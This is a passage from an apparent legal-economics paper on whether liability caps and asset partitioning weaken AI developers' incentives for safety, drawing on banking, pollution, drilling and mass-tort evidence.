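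Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, used this idea to explain why American deposit insurance worked well for almost fifty years and then ran into trouble in the early 1980s. For decades, laws had protected banks from competition, which made a bank charter valuable. As competition grew, charters lost value, and Keeley argued that banks responded by buying riskier assets and holding less capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything). He tested this in the working paper behind the article, *Deposit insurance, risk, and market power in banking* (1988), using 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986, and found that banks with more franchise value took less risk. He measured franchise value by comparing the market value of a bank's assets with their value in its accounts, and risk by the interest rate the bank paid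 on large certificates of deposit and by its ratio of capital to assets at market values.

Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan (1996), in *Banks with Something to Lose*, repeated the exercise with 938 yearly observations of more than 100 bank holding companies between 1986 and 1994. They measured risk mainly by how much a bank's share price moved from week to week. Controlling for bank size and regional income growth, they found that each extra percentage point of franchise value, relative to assets, went with about 3.6% less risk. A bank whose franchise value equaled 5% of its assets would have been about 18% less risky than a similar bank with none. When they compared each bank only with itself over time, the effect was slightly smaller, at 2.9% per percentage point.

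Banks with valuable franchises held more capital and spread their loans across more types of borrower, which made them more likely to survive losses. Demsetz and colleagues found no evidence that these banks moved out of lending, or out of relatively risky business loans, into safer assets. An AI laboratory could similarly protect itself by holding more cash, hiring better lawyers and keeping on good terms with the government, but none of this would make its models safer for third parties.

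The numbers do not transfer to AI. The average bank in the sample was worth 2% more than the book value of its assets, and the most valuable was worth 22% more. Anthropic's offer price valued it at more than six times its cash and short-term investments. The model also allows the effect of franchise value to shrink as risk falls, because a bank that is very unlikely to fail has little to gain from becoming safer. A developer that considers a catastrophe very unlikely may also see little to gain from more safety.

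Gan (2004), in *Banking market structure and financial stability*, calls the earlier results inconclusive. Later studies found that they varied with the years chosen, and some of the apparent effect could come from how economists measured it. For example, a fall in a bank's share price lowers its measured franchise value and tends to be followed by larger price swings, so low franchise value and high risk can appear together even if neither affects the bank's choices. Government insurance can also raise a bank's market value, and the standard measure then counts that subsidy as franchise value.

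Gan got around some of these problems by studying Texas savings and loans, or thrifts, which specialize in home mortgages. Oil prices collapsed in 1986, and a new federal tax law made real estate less attractive to investors. By the end of 1987, house prices in Houston were more than 30% below their 1984 level, and the thrifts' current profits had disappeared. Theory predicts that a bank in this position will play as safe as it can to survive if it has good business ahead of it, and will otherwise take the largest gamble it can find.

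Data from about 250 thrifts fit this prediction. Gan measured risk by direct investments in real estate and by brokered deposits, which are large sums that thrifts attract through brokers by paying high interest. The lower a thrift's franchise value, the more likely it was to increase its risk, and this link grew stronger after the crash. This is better evidence than a simple comparison of strong and weak banks, because the thrifts had not caused the fall in oil prices.

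The result also appears outside the United States. González, in *Bank Regulation and Risk-Taking Incentives*, studied 251 banks in 36 countries and found that banks under tighter restrictions had less valuable charters and stronger incentives to take risks. Keeley found that banks lost charter value when restrictions disappeared, so the two studies disagree about how restrictions affect a charter's value, but both link less valuable charters to stronger incentives to take risks.

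### Gambling, racing and managing other people's money

The main weakness of franchise value as a deterrent is that it can vanish, as the Texas thrifts suggest. Suppose a risky release has a 10% chance of earning a laboratory $100 billion and a 5% chance of causing a $400 billion accident. The expected gain is $10 billion and the expected harm is $20 billion, so the release is bad for society. The $900 billion laboratory, with its R of $300 billion, would expect to lose $35 billion from the accident and would refuse. It would refuse even with a $20 billion cap, because it would still expect to lose $16 billion. But if the company had already fallen behind and were worth only $10 billion, its expected loss would be $0.5 billion, and it would go ahead. The cap wouldn't affect its decision, because it couldn't pay $20 billion anyway.

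AI valuations change fast enough to make this a practical concern. Trout's 2025 article valued Anthropic at about $60 billion, a twenty-fifth of its value at the offer price, and a fall could be just as steep. If the accident itself causes the collapse, the owners still bear it as part of R, although less remains for the victims. Deterrence is at risk when a market crash or a disaster at another laboratory causes the collapse first, because it leaves a group of developers with powerful models and little to lose.

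There is some evidence of this outside banking. Trout cites studies in which firms with low operating margins had less safe products or more workplace injuries. He also draws on a model by Evans and Gilpatric (2017) in which a firm can fail because of an accident or weak profits. If accidents are the greater threat, the firm can take even more care than one that could pay for all the harm it caused, because it wants to survive. If weak profits are the greater threat, it takes less care than its limited assets alone would predict, because spending on safety lowers its profits and makes it more likely to fail that way.

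Trout thinks that AI startups are in the second position. Investors expect them to grow quickly, and a laboratory that falls behind may lose its funding long before it causes a catastrophe. In a race, the fear of losing franchise value can therefore favor speed as well as caution. Suppose the $900 billion laboratory could delay a release for more safety testing, cutting the chance of the $400 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%. Without a cap, the delay saves its owners an expected $3.5 billion. If falling behind would cost them $600 billion, the delay is worth it only if it raises the chance of falling behind by less than about 0.6 percentage points. With a $20 billion cap, the delay saves them only $1.6 billion, and the largest increase they would accept drops below 0.3 points.

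The managers who make such decisions also have different incentives from the owners. Managers usually hold their posts for a few years, and Trout argues that this makes it hard to reward them for preventing accidents that may not happen for decades. On the other hand, a manager's job, reputation and savings may all depend on a single company, while an outside shareholder can own hundreds. Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan (1997), in *Agency Problems and Risk Taking at Banks*, argue that managers' dislike of risk can offset the incentive to take risks that deposit insurance gives owners. At an AI laboratory, the outcome probably depends a good deal on the founder, because one who is confident of having solved the safety problem will not worry much about losing the company to an accident.

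A shareholder who owns shares across the industry cares less about R than the company does. If the accident drives customers to another laboratory, an index fund that holds shares in both gets back much of what it lost. The fund doesn't recover damages this way, because that money leaves the industry.

The government might also rescue a developer that it considers vital to the economy or national security. Tepco shows that a state can save a company without saving its shareholders, but a loan on easy terms or a large contract would help shareholders too. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, gives a respectable reason for a rescue: a failing laboratory might be close to a breakthrough in safety, and its staff and models could end up with a less scrupulous owner. Shareholders who expect officials to think this way have less reason to fear losing the company,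 unless officials make clear that a rescue would wipe out the shares.

### Friedman and Trout on why developers neglect safety

Friedman and Trout both believe that frontier developers spend too little on preventing catastrophes, but they disagree about why. Friedman thinks the main causes are that developers are judgment-proof for the worst disasters, that they are racing one another, and that the technology moves faster than regulators can. He uses the estimated $16 trillion cost of COVID-19 to show that no single firm could pay for such a disaster. Trout thinks that other distortions matter at least as much as judgment-proofness, chiefly the race, the industry's shared reputation, founders' overconfidence and the ease of copying a rival's safety research.

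Trout's theoretical objection is that the standard model counts only the money a firm has now, and leaves out future profits, the privileges a firm might lose in bankruptcy, and everything that people want besides money. This is a fair criticism of Shavell's model as economists usually apply it. It also applies to Friedman, who treats a firm's ability to pay as the limit on both compensation and deterrence. The laboratory with $150 billion to sell and $900 billion to lose can pay compensation only up to the first figure, but the threat of losses can deter it up to the second.

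Trout also asks whether Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash at all times in case of a major accident. He thinks not, and he is probably right, but this thought experiment is weak evidence. Neither sum is large next to what investors think these companies are worth, so the rule would hardly change what the owners could lose. We can't infer from it how they would behave if an accident could cost them ten times as much.

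Friedman's evidence on the race is somewhat better. He cites reports that laboratories rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after release, and OpenAI's decision to disband the team that worked on controlling future superhuman systems. In a survey of machine learning researchers, 70% said that safety research should have a higher priority. This suggests neglect, but a judgment-proof firm would neglect safety too, so the evidence doesn't show which cause is stronger. Friedman also quotes Musk's more specific explanation of his own change of heart. Musk said he had been "dragging [his] feet" on AI and humanoid robots until he decided that others would build them whether he did or not.

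The size of the disaster explains much of the disagreement. In the example of the delayed release, the $900 billion laboratory could pay for the $400 billion accident in full, and its owners would lose more than the harm itself. The laboratory would still refuse the delay if it made falling behind one percentage point more likely. Judgment-proofness doesn't cause that refusal, and making the firm richer would not change it, which supports Trout.

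For a $16 trillion pandemic, the same delay would prevent an expected $80 billion of harm. But the owners can't lose more than their $900 billion company, so the delay would save them only $4.5 billion in expectation, and they would again refuse it if it made falling behind one percentage point more likely. If they could lose the whole $16 trillion, they would accept the delay even if it made falling behind 13 points more likely. In this case, Friedman is right that limited wealth is a main cause of the neglect. Franchise value raises the amount of harm at which a developer becomes judgment-proof, but even Anthropic's $1.5 trillion is less than a tenth of the harm in his example.

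Friedman proposes making the other frontier developers pay whatever the liable one could not. In the version he thinks best limits moral hazard, they would pay only after that firm had exhausted its own money, so the scheme would not increase its owners' losses. He also considers an earlier trigger, which might suit AI better because it could keep a valuable firm afloat, but it could also reduce the owners' losses. Any extra care would have to come from rivals watching one another. Friedman would charge safer firms less, but he suggests estimating risk from computing power, the number of model parameters and AI revenue. These mostly measure size, so a careful laboratory would pay as much as a careless one with the same figures.

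## Can a developer put its assets out of claimants' reach?

The owners of a $900 billion laboratory can protect it by preventing accidents or by limiting how much of it accident victims can reach. They can do the latter through asset partitioning, dividing the business among legal entities so that claims against one cannot reach the assets of the others. If this is cheap and courts allow it, a developer has less to lose than one would estimate from its accounts and share price, and some caps that look low for a rich company are too high to change how much it could lose.

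### Ways to have less to lose

The simplest method is to put hazardous work in a thin subsidiary, a company with little money of its own. Limited liability protects a parent company just as it protects any other shareholder. If a subsidiary with $1 billion causes $100 billion of harm, the parent normally loses only its shares in the subsidiary. Che and Spier (2008), in *Strategic Judgment Proofing*, describe owners of large New York taxi fleets who split their fleets into companies with just two or three medallions (licenses to run a cab) each.

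A company can also borrow against its property. If the company fails, a secured lender takes the property and victims get only what is left, whereas unsecured lenders normally share equally with victims. Taxi medallions were worth about $275,000 each in the 1990s, but victims who tried to seize one often found that the owner had already borrowed against most of its value.

Leasing keeps equipment out of victims' reach because the developer never owns it. But a developer that rents a data center keeps the cash it would have spent buying one, and victims may well prefer the cash, since data centers would be hard to sell at a good price after an AI disaster.

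Victims lose when a developer pays out borrowed or saved cash to its shareholders. The developer in the earlier examples has $50 billion to lose and could cause a $100 billion accident. Under strict liability, it spends $200 million on safety. If it borrows $35 billion against its assets and pays that out as a dividend, it has only $15 billion to lose, so it spends nothing on safety and the chance of the accident doubles to 2%. The owners' expected cost falls from $0.7 billion to $0.3 billion, while expected harm rises from $1 billion to $2 billion.

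Contracts are a weaker method. The Future of Life Institute complains that frontier developers use them to push responsibility onto smaller companies, which have little ability to test or fix the model. A contract can stop a customer from suing over its own losses and require it to reimburse the developer for other people's claims. But people who haven't signed the contract can still sue the developer. And a promise of reimbursement from a startup with $5 million is worth at most $5 million, which hardly helps a developer facing claims from a catastrophe.

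### How far would an owner go?

Che and Spier model an owner whom nothing restrains. In their example, an entrepreneur needs $300 to buy a taxi medallion that keeps its value and will earn another $200. The taxi has a 20% chance of doing $1,000 of harm, or 10% if the entrepreneur makes an effort that costs $18. The effort is worthwhile because it prevents $100 of expected harm.

Suppose the $300 loan is secured. After an accident, the lender takes the medallion and the victims get the $200. The lender bears no risk and the model sets the risk-free rate at zero, so the lender charges no interest. The entrepreneur has $200 to lose and takes care, because doing so saves $20 on average.

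If the victims ranked ahead of the lender instead, the lender would lose everything in an accident and would charge at least 11% for the risk. The entrepreneur would then have only about $167 to lose. Taking care would save the entrepreneur $16.70, which is less than it costs, so the entrepreneur would not take care. For a loan of a given size, security makes the borrower more careful, even though it takes money from victims.

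But the entrepreneur also chooses the size of the loan. Nothing in the model prevents the entrepreneur from borrowing the full $500 against the medallion and its earnings and spending the extra $200 at once. The victims could then collect nothing, and the entrepreneur would take no care.

In the general model, a firm with a certain future cash flow, v, and secured debt, D, has v − D to lose. Borrowing another dollar and paying it out saves the owners a dollar whenever the harm exceeds what is left, so the expected gain is

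P(H > v − D).

This is positive as long as some possible accident would exhaust what remains. The firm therefore borrows up to v and takes no care, even if it could originally have paid for the worst accident. The saving from a lower statutory cap has the same formula, with K in place of v − D, so secured debt works like a liability cap that the firm sets for itself.

Che and Spier compare several remedies. Ranking victims ahead of lenders stops the excess borrowing but raises the interest rate and weakens the incentive to take care, as in the example. Making lenders liable for whatever the borrower can't pay is worse, because the interest rate rises to about 30% and leaves the entrepreneur with $111 to lose. Che and Spier prefer a "Limited Seniority Rule", under which secured loans rank ahead of victims up to a limit and any further borrowing ranks behind them. With a limit of $300, the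 entrepreneur borrows only what the taxi costs and takes care. Setting the right limit would be much harder for an AI developer that plans to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing power.

The model's prediction is too extreme for AI laboratories. The model assumes that lenders know exactly what the firm will earn and that the owners lose nothing by taking the money out. But no one can reliably predict a laboratory's future profits, and the laboratory needs its cash to buy computing power. Anthropic has built up a large cash reserve, nearly the opposite of what the model predicts.

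### Small firms in dangerous industries

Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) looked for partitioning across the American economy, focusing on hazards such as occupational disease, where many years pass between exposure and illness. A large company can leave the dangerous task to a small supplier, which may have closed by the time anyone falls ill. Che and Spier report that Ringleb and Wiggins ran regressions on the entry of small firms between 1967 and 1980 and attributed a 20% increase in the number of small corporations to large companies outsourcing risky work.

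That is a bold inference, because a count of new firms does not show who gave them their work or why. The federal government also set up its workplace safety and environmental agencies in the early 1970s, and small firms might have multiplied in dangerous industries because inspectors scrutinized them less.

Later evidence is mixed. Brooks, cited by Che and Spier, found that oil companies responded to greater liability by bringing more of their operations in-house. *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, a study of state laws that made polluters strictly liable, found that small firms may have specialized in riskier processes but that their number had not necessarily grown. It also found that strict liability made pollution releases rarer and less severe, so any partitioning had not canceled the deterrent effect.

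The delay that Ringleb and Wiggins emphasize also matters less for many AI accidents. A cyberattack does most of its damage within days, and the company that ran the model would probably still exist when the victims sued.

### Polluting subsidiaries after Bestfoods

*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) has a much better test because a court changed the law for some plants and not others. Under the Superfund law of 1980, the federal government can make the owners and operators of a toxic site pay to clean it up. Federal appeals courts disagreed about when a parent company counted as an operator of its subsidiary's site. Some held the parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary, or even if it only had the power to. Others required proof that the parent had abused the corporate form.

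In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court rejected the broad tests. A parent is now liable as an operator only if it takes a direct part in running the site. It can appoint the subsidiary's directors, approve its budget and set its general policies without becoming liable. The decision gave parents new protection in regions where courts had used the broad tests and changed little elsewhere.

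Akey and Appel compared the two groups of plants from 1994 to 2003, looking at plants that had the same parent or used the same chemicals. Their sample covers 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each. In the five years after the decision, the newly protected plants released about 5% to 9% more toxic waste into the ground than the others. They also cut pollution-reducing changes to their production processes by 15% to 17%. Output and employment did not measurably change, so the extra pollution apparently came from less care.

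The effect was concentrated in subsidiaries closer to insolvency. The theory predicts this, because a parent's liability matters only when the subsidiary cannot pay. Investors also reacted, and shares in the parents most exposed to the decision rose about 1% more than expected around the Supreme Court hearing.

This is strong evidence that thin subsidiaries weaken deterrence, although the effect is modest. The change studied was also partial, since subsidiaries remained liable and other environmental rules still applied. The Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* reports a much larger figure, with each extra layer of companies associated with 39% more toxic emissions. That association may not be causal, because companies with naturally dirtier operations may have had other reasons to add layers.

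### Texas makes its drillers carry cover

*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) studied the opposite change, a law that made it harder to escape liability through bankruptcy. The law, which Texas passed in June 2001, required every oil and gas operator to post a bond, a kind of insurance against environmental costs the operator might not pay. Premiums depended on the operator's finances and safety record, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). The requirement took effect for each operator when it renewed its annual license, starting in March 2002.

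Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”* puts the exit rate for the smallest fifth of drillers at 28.3% in the year the rule took effect, up from 16.5% the year before. The rate for the largest fifth rose only from 7.0% to 7.1%. Most of the lost production went to larger firms with better environmental records.

Departing firms went from abandoning about 16 unplugged wells a month to about three. Violations of water protection rules fell by roughly a quarter. Well blowouts fell by 69% relative to the number of active drilling rigs, or by 51% when Boomhower used neighboring Louisiana as a comparison. The blowout figures are the least certain because he could not reliably match blowouts to individual operators.

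These results are better evidence about poor firms than about rich firms that split themselves up, because most of the small drillers seem not to have been parts of larger firms. State records linked only 1,175 of the 10,489 operators to another operator with related owners, and treating related operators as one firm made little difference.

Large firms can shed liabilities by selling the assets that carry them to smaller, undercapitalized firms. In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman find that low-revenue oil and gas wells are especially likely to pass to lower-revenue firms. The wells then produce about as much as similar wells but are less likely to be plugged. According to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks to smaller, undercapitalized* (2026), the data cover California, Texas, Colorado and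 Pennsylvania, and some transfers may also save costs. An AI developer could do something similar by selling an aging model to a startup that cannot afford to monitor it.

### When courts reach the owner

Three bodies of law limit these methods. One is veil piercing, which lets courts make a company's owners pay its debts. Courts usually want evidence of abuse, such as fraud or a failure to keep the company's business separate from its owners'. Underfunding the company is rarely enough. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a cab owner had divided his taxis among thinly funded corporations, and New York's highest court held that this alone did not justify piercing the veil.

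Direct liability is a bigger obstacle for an AI developer. Limited liability shields a parent from liability for its subsidiary's wrongs, but not for its own. If the parent's researchers train the model, test it and decide when to release it, the parent can hardly claim that it only owns shares in the business. To avoid direct liability, it would have to move those people into the subsidiary, along with much of what makes the company valuable.

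Fraudulent-transfer law lets creditors recover property that a company transferred to keep it from them. They can also recover property that the company transferred for too little in return, if it was insolvent or the transfer left it with unreasonably little money for its business. In most states, creditors have about four years to bring a claim. The $35 billion dividend in the earlier example would be the weak point of the developer's plan, because the company received nothing for it. The secured loan is much safer because the company received $35 billion in cash.

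Kerr-McGee, an oil and chemical company, tried to put its assets out of claimants' reach and failed. In 2006 it finished spinning off its chemicals business as Tronox, which took on decades of environmental liabilities and went bankrupt in 2009. According to *Environmental Spinoffs* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2020), this kind of spinoff appears to be an egregious attempt to avoid legal obligations. A bankruptcy judge ruled in 2013 that the transfer was fraudulent, and Anadarko, which had since bought Kerr-McGee, settled for $5.15 billion.

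However, Kerr-McGee already had the liabilities when it split. A developer that splits off its assets years before an accident would not yet have any victims, so later victims would have to show that it meant to cheat future creditors or left itself too little money for its risks. That is difficult when there is no agreed probability of an AI catastrophe.

### Johnson & Johnson's three attempts

The best-known modern test involves Johnson & Johnson, which was worth hundreds of billions of dollars and had a top credit rating when it faced tens of thousands of claims that its talc powder had caused cancer. In October 2021 it used the Texas Two-Step, which relies on a Texas law that allows a company to divide in two and allocate its assets and debts between the halves. Johnson & Johnson divided its consumer subsidiary and put the talc claims into a new company, LTL Management, which filed for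 bankruptcy two days later. *Designing Designer Bankruptcy* explains that the method is attractive because the main business avoids bankruptcy altogether.

Johnson & Johnson had promised to fund LTL's talc payments up to the value of the consumer business, which was about $61.5 billion. Without such a promise, the claimants would have had a strong argument that dividing the business was a fraudulent transfer. But the promise also led a federal appeals court to order LTL's bankruptcy case dismissed in January 2023, because a company with that much support was not in financial distress.

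LTL filed again about two hours after the first case formally ended, with less generous funding and a proposed settlement of $8.9 billion. A judge dismissed that case in July 2023. Johnson & Johnson tried a third time in 2024, in Texas, through another subsidiary, Red River Talc. Many claimants supported the plan, but a judge rejected it in March 2025 because of problems with the vote and with the protection it gave other companies. Johnson & Johnson then said it would return to fighting the claims in the ordinary courts.

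So a very rich company failed three times to confine a mass liability to a subsidiary. It did gain time, because most of the lawsuits were paused for much of the first two attempts. Other companies have done better in other courts. Bestwall, a subsidiary that Georgia-Pacific created to hold asbestos claims, filed for bankruptcy in 2017, and in 2025 a different federal appeals court refused to dismiss the case.

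The law firm Skadden still suggests that companies with mass-tort exposure consider selling the entity that holds the liabilities to a specialized buyer. Skadden could earn fees from such deals, but it also reports that several industrial companies have recently completed them.

### How the AI developers are organized

OpenAI has the most complicated history. The New York Times's 2023 copyright lawsuit named eight OpenAI entities as defendants, along with Microsoft. In October 2025, OpenAI reorganized its business as OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose). A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls it and initially held about 26% of the shares, while Microsoft held about 27%. If an OpenAI model caused a disaster, limited liability would protect both shareholders unless they had done something wrong themselves. OpenAI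 said the structure would let it raise capital while keeping the nonprofit in control.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and it set up a trust to elect most of its directors. The trust affects who runs the company, but the company still owns its cash, so neither feature moves money out of victims' reach.

SpaceX, which owns xAI, could gain more from a partition because it also has valuable rocket and satellite businesses. Buyers often keep an acquired company as a separate subsidiary so that its old debts and lawsuits stay there. If SpaceX does this with xAI and stays out of its operations, people harmed by an xAI model might be unable to collect from the rocket and satellite businesses. But the separation protects those businesses much less if SpaceX's own engineers build the models or SpaceX guarantees xAI's debts.

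The largest examples of partitioning involve data centers. In October 2025, Meta and funds managed by Blue Owl Capital announced a joint venture to develop Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana for about $27 billion. The Blue Owl funds own 80%, Meta owns 20%, and Meta rents the buildings. The same month, xAI reportedly arranged a $20 billion vehicle to buy Nvidia chips, borrow against them and lease them to xAI.

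These vehicles serve an ordinary financial purpose by letting outside investors pay for the equipment and keeping much of the borrowing off the developer's balance sheet. Claimants against Meta cannot seize the investors' 80% of Hyperion, but Meta did not spend its own cash on that share. Victims could still lose indirectly, because Meta has guaranteed part of the buildings' future value. If Meta went bankrupt, investors with a claim under that guarantee would compete with victims for its assets.

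No public document appears to show that a frontier developer adopted any of these structures to keep money from future accident victims. Motive matters when a court decides whether a transfer was fraudulent, but it matters less for deterrence, because a developer does not risk losing assets to victims who cannot reach them, whatever its reason for adopting the structure.

### Corporations run by AI agents

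A recent proposal could make partitioning assets much easier. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that the law should recognize "Algorithmic Corporations", or A-corps, which humans would own and AI agents would run. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Each of its official actions would carry a secure digital certificate, so a victim could trace it to the A-corp and its human owners.

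The A-corp is meant to identify which of many interacting agents caused a harm, and to give agents an incentive to obey the law. Arbel and colleagues argue that agents need money and computing power to achieve almost any goal. An A-corp that commits a tort may have to pay damages, leaving its agents with fewer resources. The agents would therefore take precautions. The human owners could also be responsible if they could reasonably have prevented the harm.

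The strength of the incentive depends on how much money the A-corp has. Suppose a developer puts $1 billion into a single A-corp that runs 1,000 agents, any of which could do $100 million of harm. The A-corp can pay for such an accident in full. If the developer instead gives each agent its own A-corp with $1 million, the victims of such an accident can collect only 1% of their loss unless the owner is liable too. The taxi fleet used the same structure, but software could create the companies in seconds.

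Arbel and colleagues also expect competition to eliminate badly run A-corps because they will waste their resources. But an A-corp that saves money by skipping precautions can outcompete a careful one for years before it has an accident. If lawmakers created A-corps and gave their owners ordinary limited liability, they would need to require each A-corp to hold enough assets or insurance to pay claims. The Future of Life Institute's model bill takes the opposite approach. Under it, an AI model could not bear legal responsibility, and a developer could not use the defense that the model had acted on its own.

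### Would a cap stop developers from partitioning?

A supporter of caps could argue that a cap gives a developer less reason to partition its assets to shield them from claimants, so victims might collect more than they would under unlimited liability.

The argument can work. Suppose the $50 billion developer is strictly liable and can partition itself so that claimants can reach only $15 billion, but would pay fees, taxes and higher interest to do so. Without a cap, partitioning reduces its expected cost from $700 million to $300 million, so it will pay up to $400 million to partition. With a $40 billion cap, its expected cost is already $600 million before partitioning, so it will pay only up to $300 million. The table shows what the developer does at three prices for partitioning.

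| Cost of partitioning | No cap | $40 billion cap | $10 billion cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | Partitions; 2% chance of accident | Partitions; 2% | Stays whole; 2% |
| $350 million | Partitions; 2% | Stays whole; 1% | Stays whole; 2% |
| $500 million | Stays whole; 1% | Stays whole; 1% | Stays whole; 2% |

In the middle row, the $40 billion cap stops the firm from partitioning, halves the chance of an accident and lets victims collect $40 billion instead of $15 billion. The cap has these benefits only if partitioning costs between $300 million and $400 million. Below that range the firm partitions despite the cap, and above it the firm would not partition even without one.

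The $10 billion cap stops the firm from partitioning its assets, however much partitioning costs, but only by giving it more protection than the partition would. The firm spends nothing on safety, and victims collect $10 billion. The argument that a cap discourages partitioning is even weaker under negligence. The firm already avoids liability by spending $0.5 billion on due care, so the $40 billion cap does not reduce what it would gain by partitioning.

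A cap also protects companies that would never have partitioned their assets. Alphabet's Google subsidiary contains both the Gemini models and the search business, and separating them would be expensive and legally risky. A $40 billion cap would shield about $375 billion of Alphabet's net assets without a separation. Johnson & Johnson tried for more than three years to obtain much weaker protection and failed.

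Legislators who worry about partitioning could offer the cap only to developers whose parent company guarantees payment up to the full amount. To get the protection, a parent would have to put its own assets behind the subsidiary. Legislators could also follow Texas and require a developer to prove, before it releases a model, that it can pay. This would discourage subsidiaries with few assets without reducing what a rich parent owes.

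## How much of the harm would a developer be ordered to pay for?

Before anyone can go looking for a developer's assets, a court has to order it to pay. The examples so far have mostly assumed that courts charge the developer for the whole harm, so that payable liability, L, equals H. In practice, some victims cannot prove their case, the law ignores some kinds of loss, and many people never sue. A better formula is

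L = λH,

where λ (lambda) is the share of the harm that counts as payable liability.

### What happens if courts charge for a quarter of the harm

The developer pays the smallest of λH, A and K. It reaches the cap when the harm is K/λ. Without a cap, it would run out of money when the harm is A/λ. If the developer has $100 billion at risk and λ is 0.25, a $10 billion cap makes no difference until the harm passes $40 billion. Without the cap, the developer could pay everything it owed until the harm passed $400 billion.

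| Harm | Payment if λ = 1, no cap | Payment if λ = 1, $10 billion cap | Payment if λ = 0.25, no cap | Payment if λ = 0.25, $10 billion cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $20 billion | $10 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| $40 billion | $40 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| $100 billion | $100 billion | $10 billion | $25 billion | $10 billion |
| $400 billion | $100 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion | $10 billion |

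If a developer is ordered to pay for only a small share of the harm it causes, its liability will reach the cap or exceed its assets less often. But without a cap, it will also pay less for every harm below $400 billion.

The developer with $50 billion to lose, which could cause a $100 billion accident, would owe only $25 billion if λ were 0.25, so a $40 billion cap would no longer affect it. Under strict liability it would still spend $0.2 billion on safety. Under negligence it would stop taking due care, because due care costs $0.5 billion, while spending $0.2 billion and accepting a 1% chance of owing $25 billion has an expected cost of $0.45 billion. Negligence keeps its advantage here only if λ is above 0.3. If λ were 0.1, the firm would spend nothing on safety under either rule, just as it would under a $10 billion cap.

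These figures assume that courts always award a quarter of the harm. They might instead award all of it in one case out of four and nothing in the others. A successful claim would then be for the full harm, so the firm would reach a $10 billion cap at $10 billion of harm. In a $100 billion accident, it would have a one-in-four chance of losing its $50 billion, an average loss of $12.5 billion, and under strict liability it would spend nothing on safety. An uncertain award of full damages therefore deters a firm of limited wealth less than a guaranteed award of partial damages. Problems of proof tend to make awards uncertain, while rules that exclude some losses make them partial.

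### Proving fault and causation

American developers are liable for negligence by default, so a victim usually has to prove fault. Ramakrishnan writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that products liability would sometimes remove this burden. In 2025 a federal court in Florida treated a chatbot as a product, but the question remains open in most states. Products liability also covers only what a company sells or distributes, so it would not help people harmed by a stolen model or by one the developer was using internally.

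Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, reports that many tort scholars think the opacity of AI will usually make fault infeasible to prove. Ramakrishnan considers this worry exaggerated because a court can examine the developer's tests, safety policies and decision to release the model without knowing how the model reached its output, just as it can decide whether a driver was careless without understanding the driver's brain. He would also let a jury infer carelessness from an obvious malfunction, such as a chatbot encouraging a user to commit suicide, but courts have not yet adopted that rule for AI.

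Developers that follow ordinary industry practice are a harder case. Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that a developer that ran all the standard tests would probably escape liability if a criminal then got around its safeguards, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold. In car accident cases, courts ask whether the driver was speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model can itself be negligent. Pennsylvania's highest court said much the same in 2014 about selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also says he found no case in which a developer answered a complaint by claiming its model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers instead said they had taken reasonable precautions, which is the defense that worries Weil.

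The victim must also overcome the causation defense, for example by showing that a round of testing the developer skipped would have prevented the harm. Ramakrishnan expects judges to be flexible about this, as they were when asbestos victims could not tell whose fibers had made them ill. Judges tend to be most flexible when the defendant was plainly negligent, so λ may be higher for a reckless developer than for a slightly careless one.

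A developer that runs a model on its own servers can record what users do with it. But if hackers use an open-weight model, which anyone can copy and run, their victims may never find out which model to blame. Ramakrishnan points out that this gives developers a reason to release models openly, which is riskier.

### Criminals who misuse a model

Many of the worst AI disasters people imagine involve a terrorist or hacker, and courts are often reluctant to make a company pay for a stranger's crime. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. He thinks virtually all courts would refuse to hold the developer liable merely because its model made the theft possible. Courts have similarly ruled that car dealers don't have to check whether their customers have driving licenses.

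Courts are stricter about things that are dangerous in anyone's hands. In 2008 Florida's Supreme Court held that an organization that keeps anthrax has a duty to guard it against theft and criminal use. A model that could design a new pathogen seems closer to anthrax than to a car, so a developer that failed to secure it could owe a great deal. But the victims would still have to prove carelessness. Courts have generally refused to hold companies that sell dangerous items, as opposed to the people who use them, strictly liable for abnormally dangerous activities.

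### Losses that courts leave out

Even a victim who proves fault and causation may not recover everything. The largest gap is probably pure economic loss, financial loss that does not result from injury to the claimant's own body or property. If a cyberattack burns out a factory's generators, the owner can claim for the generators and for the sales lost while replacing them. A customer who loses money waiting for the factory's goods usually can't claim anything.

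Courts have long limited negligence claims for purely financial losses. In *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), a dry dock damaged a steamboat's propeller, and the Supreme Court denied compensation to the company that had chartered the boat. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court barred a negligence claim by a lender that had relied on a careless audit. Ramakrishnan says that, by the same reasoning, a negligent developer would owe nothing to a stranger whom its model tricked out of money. Courts also allow negligence claims for severe emotional distress only in narrow circumstances. He proposes that courts hold developers liable for these harms when a model does something that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it.

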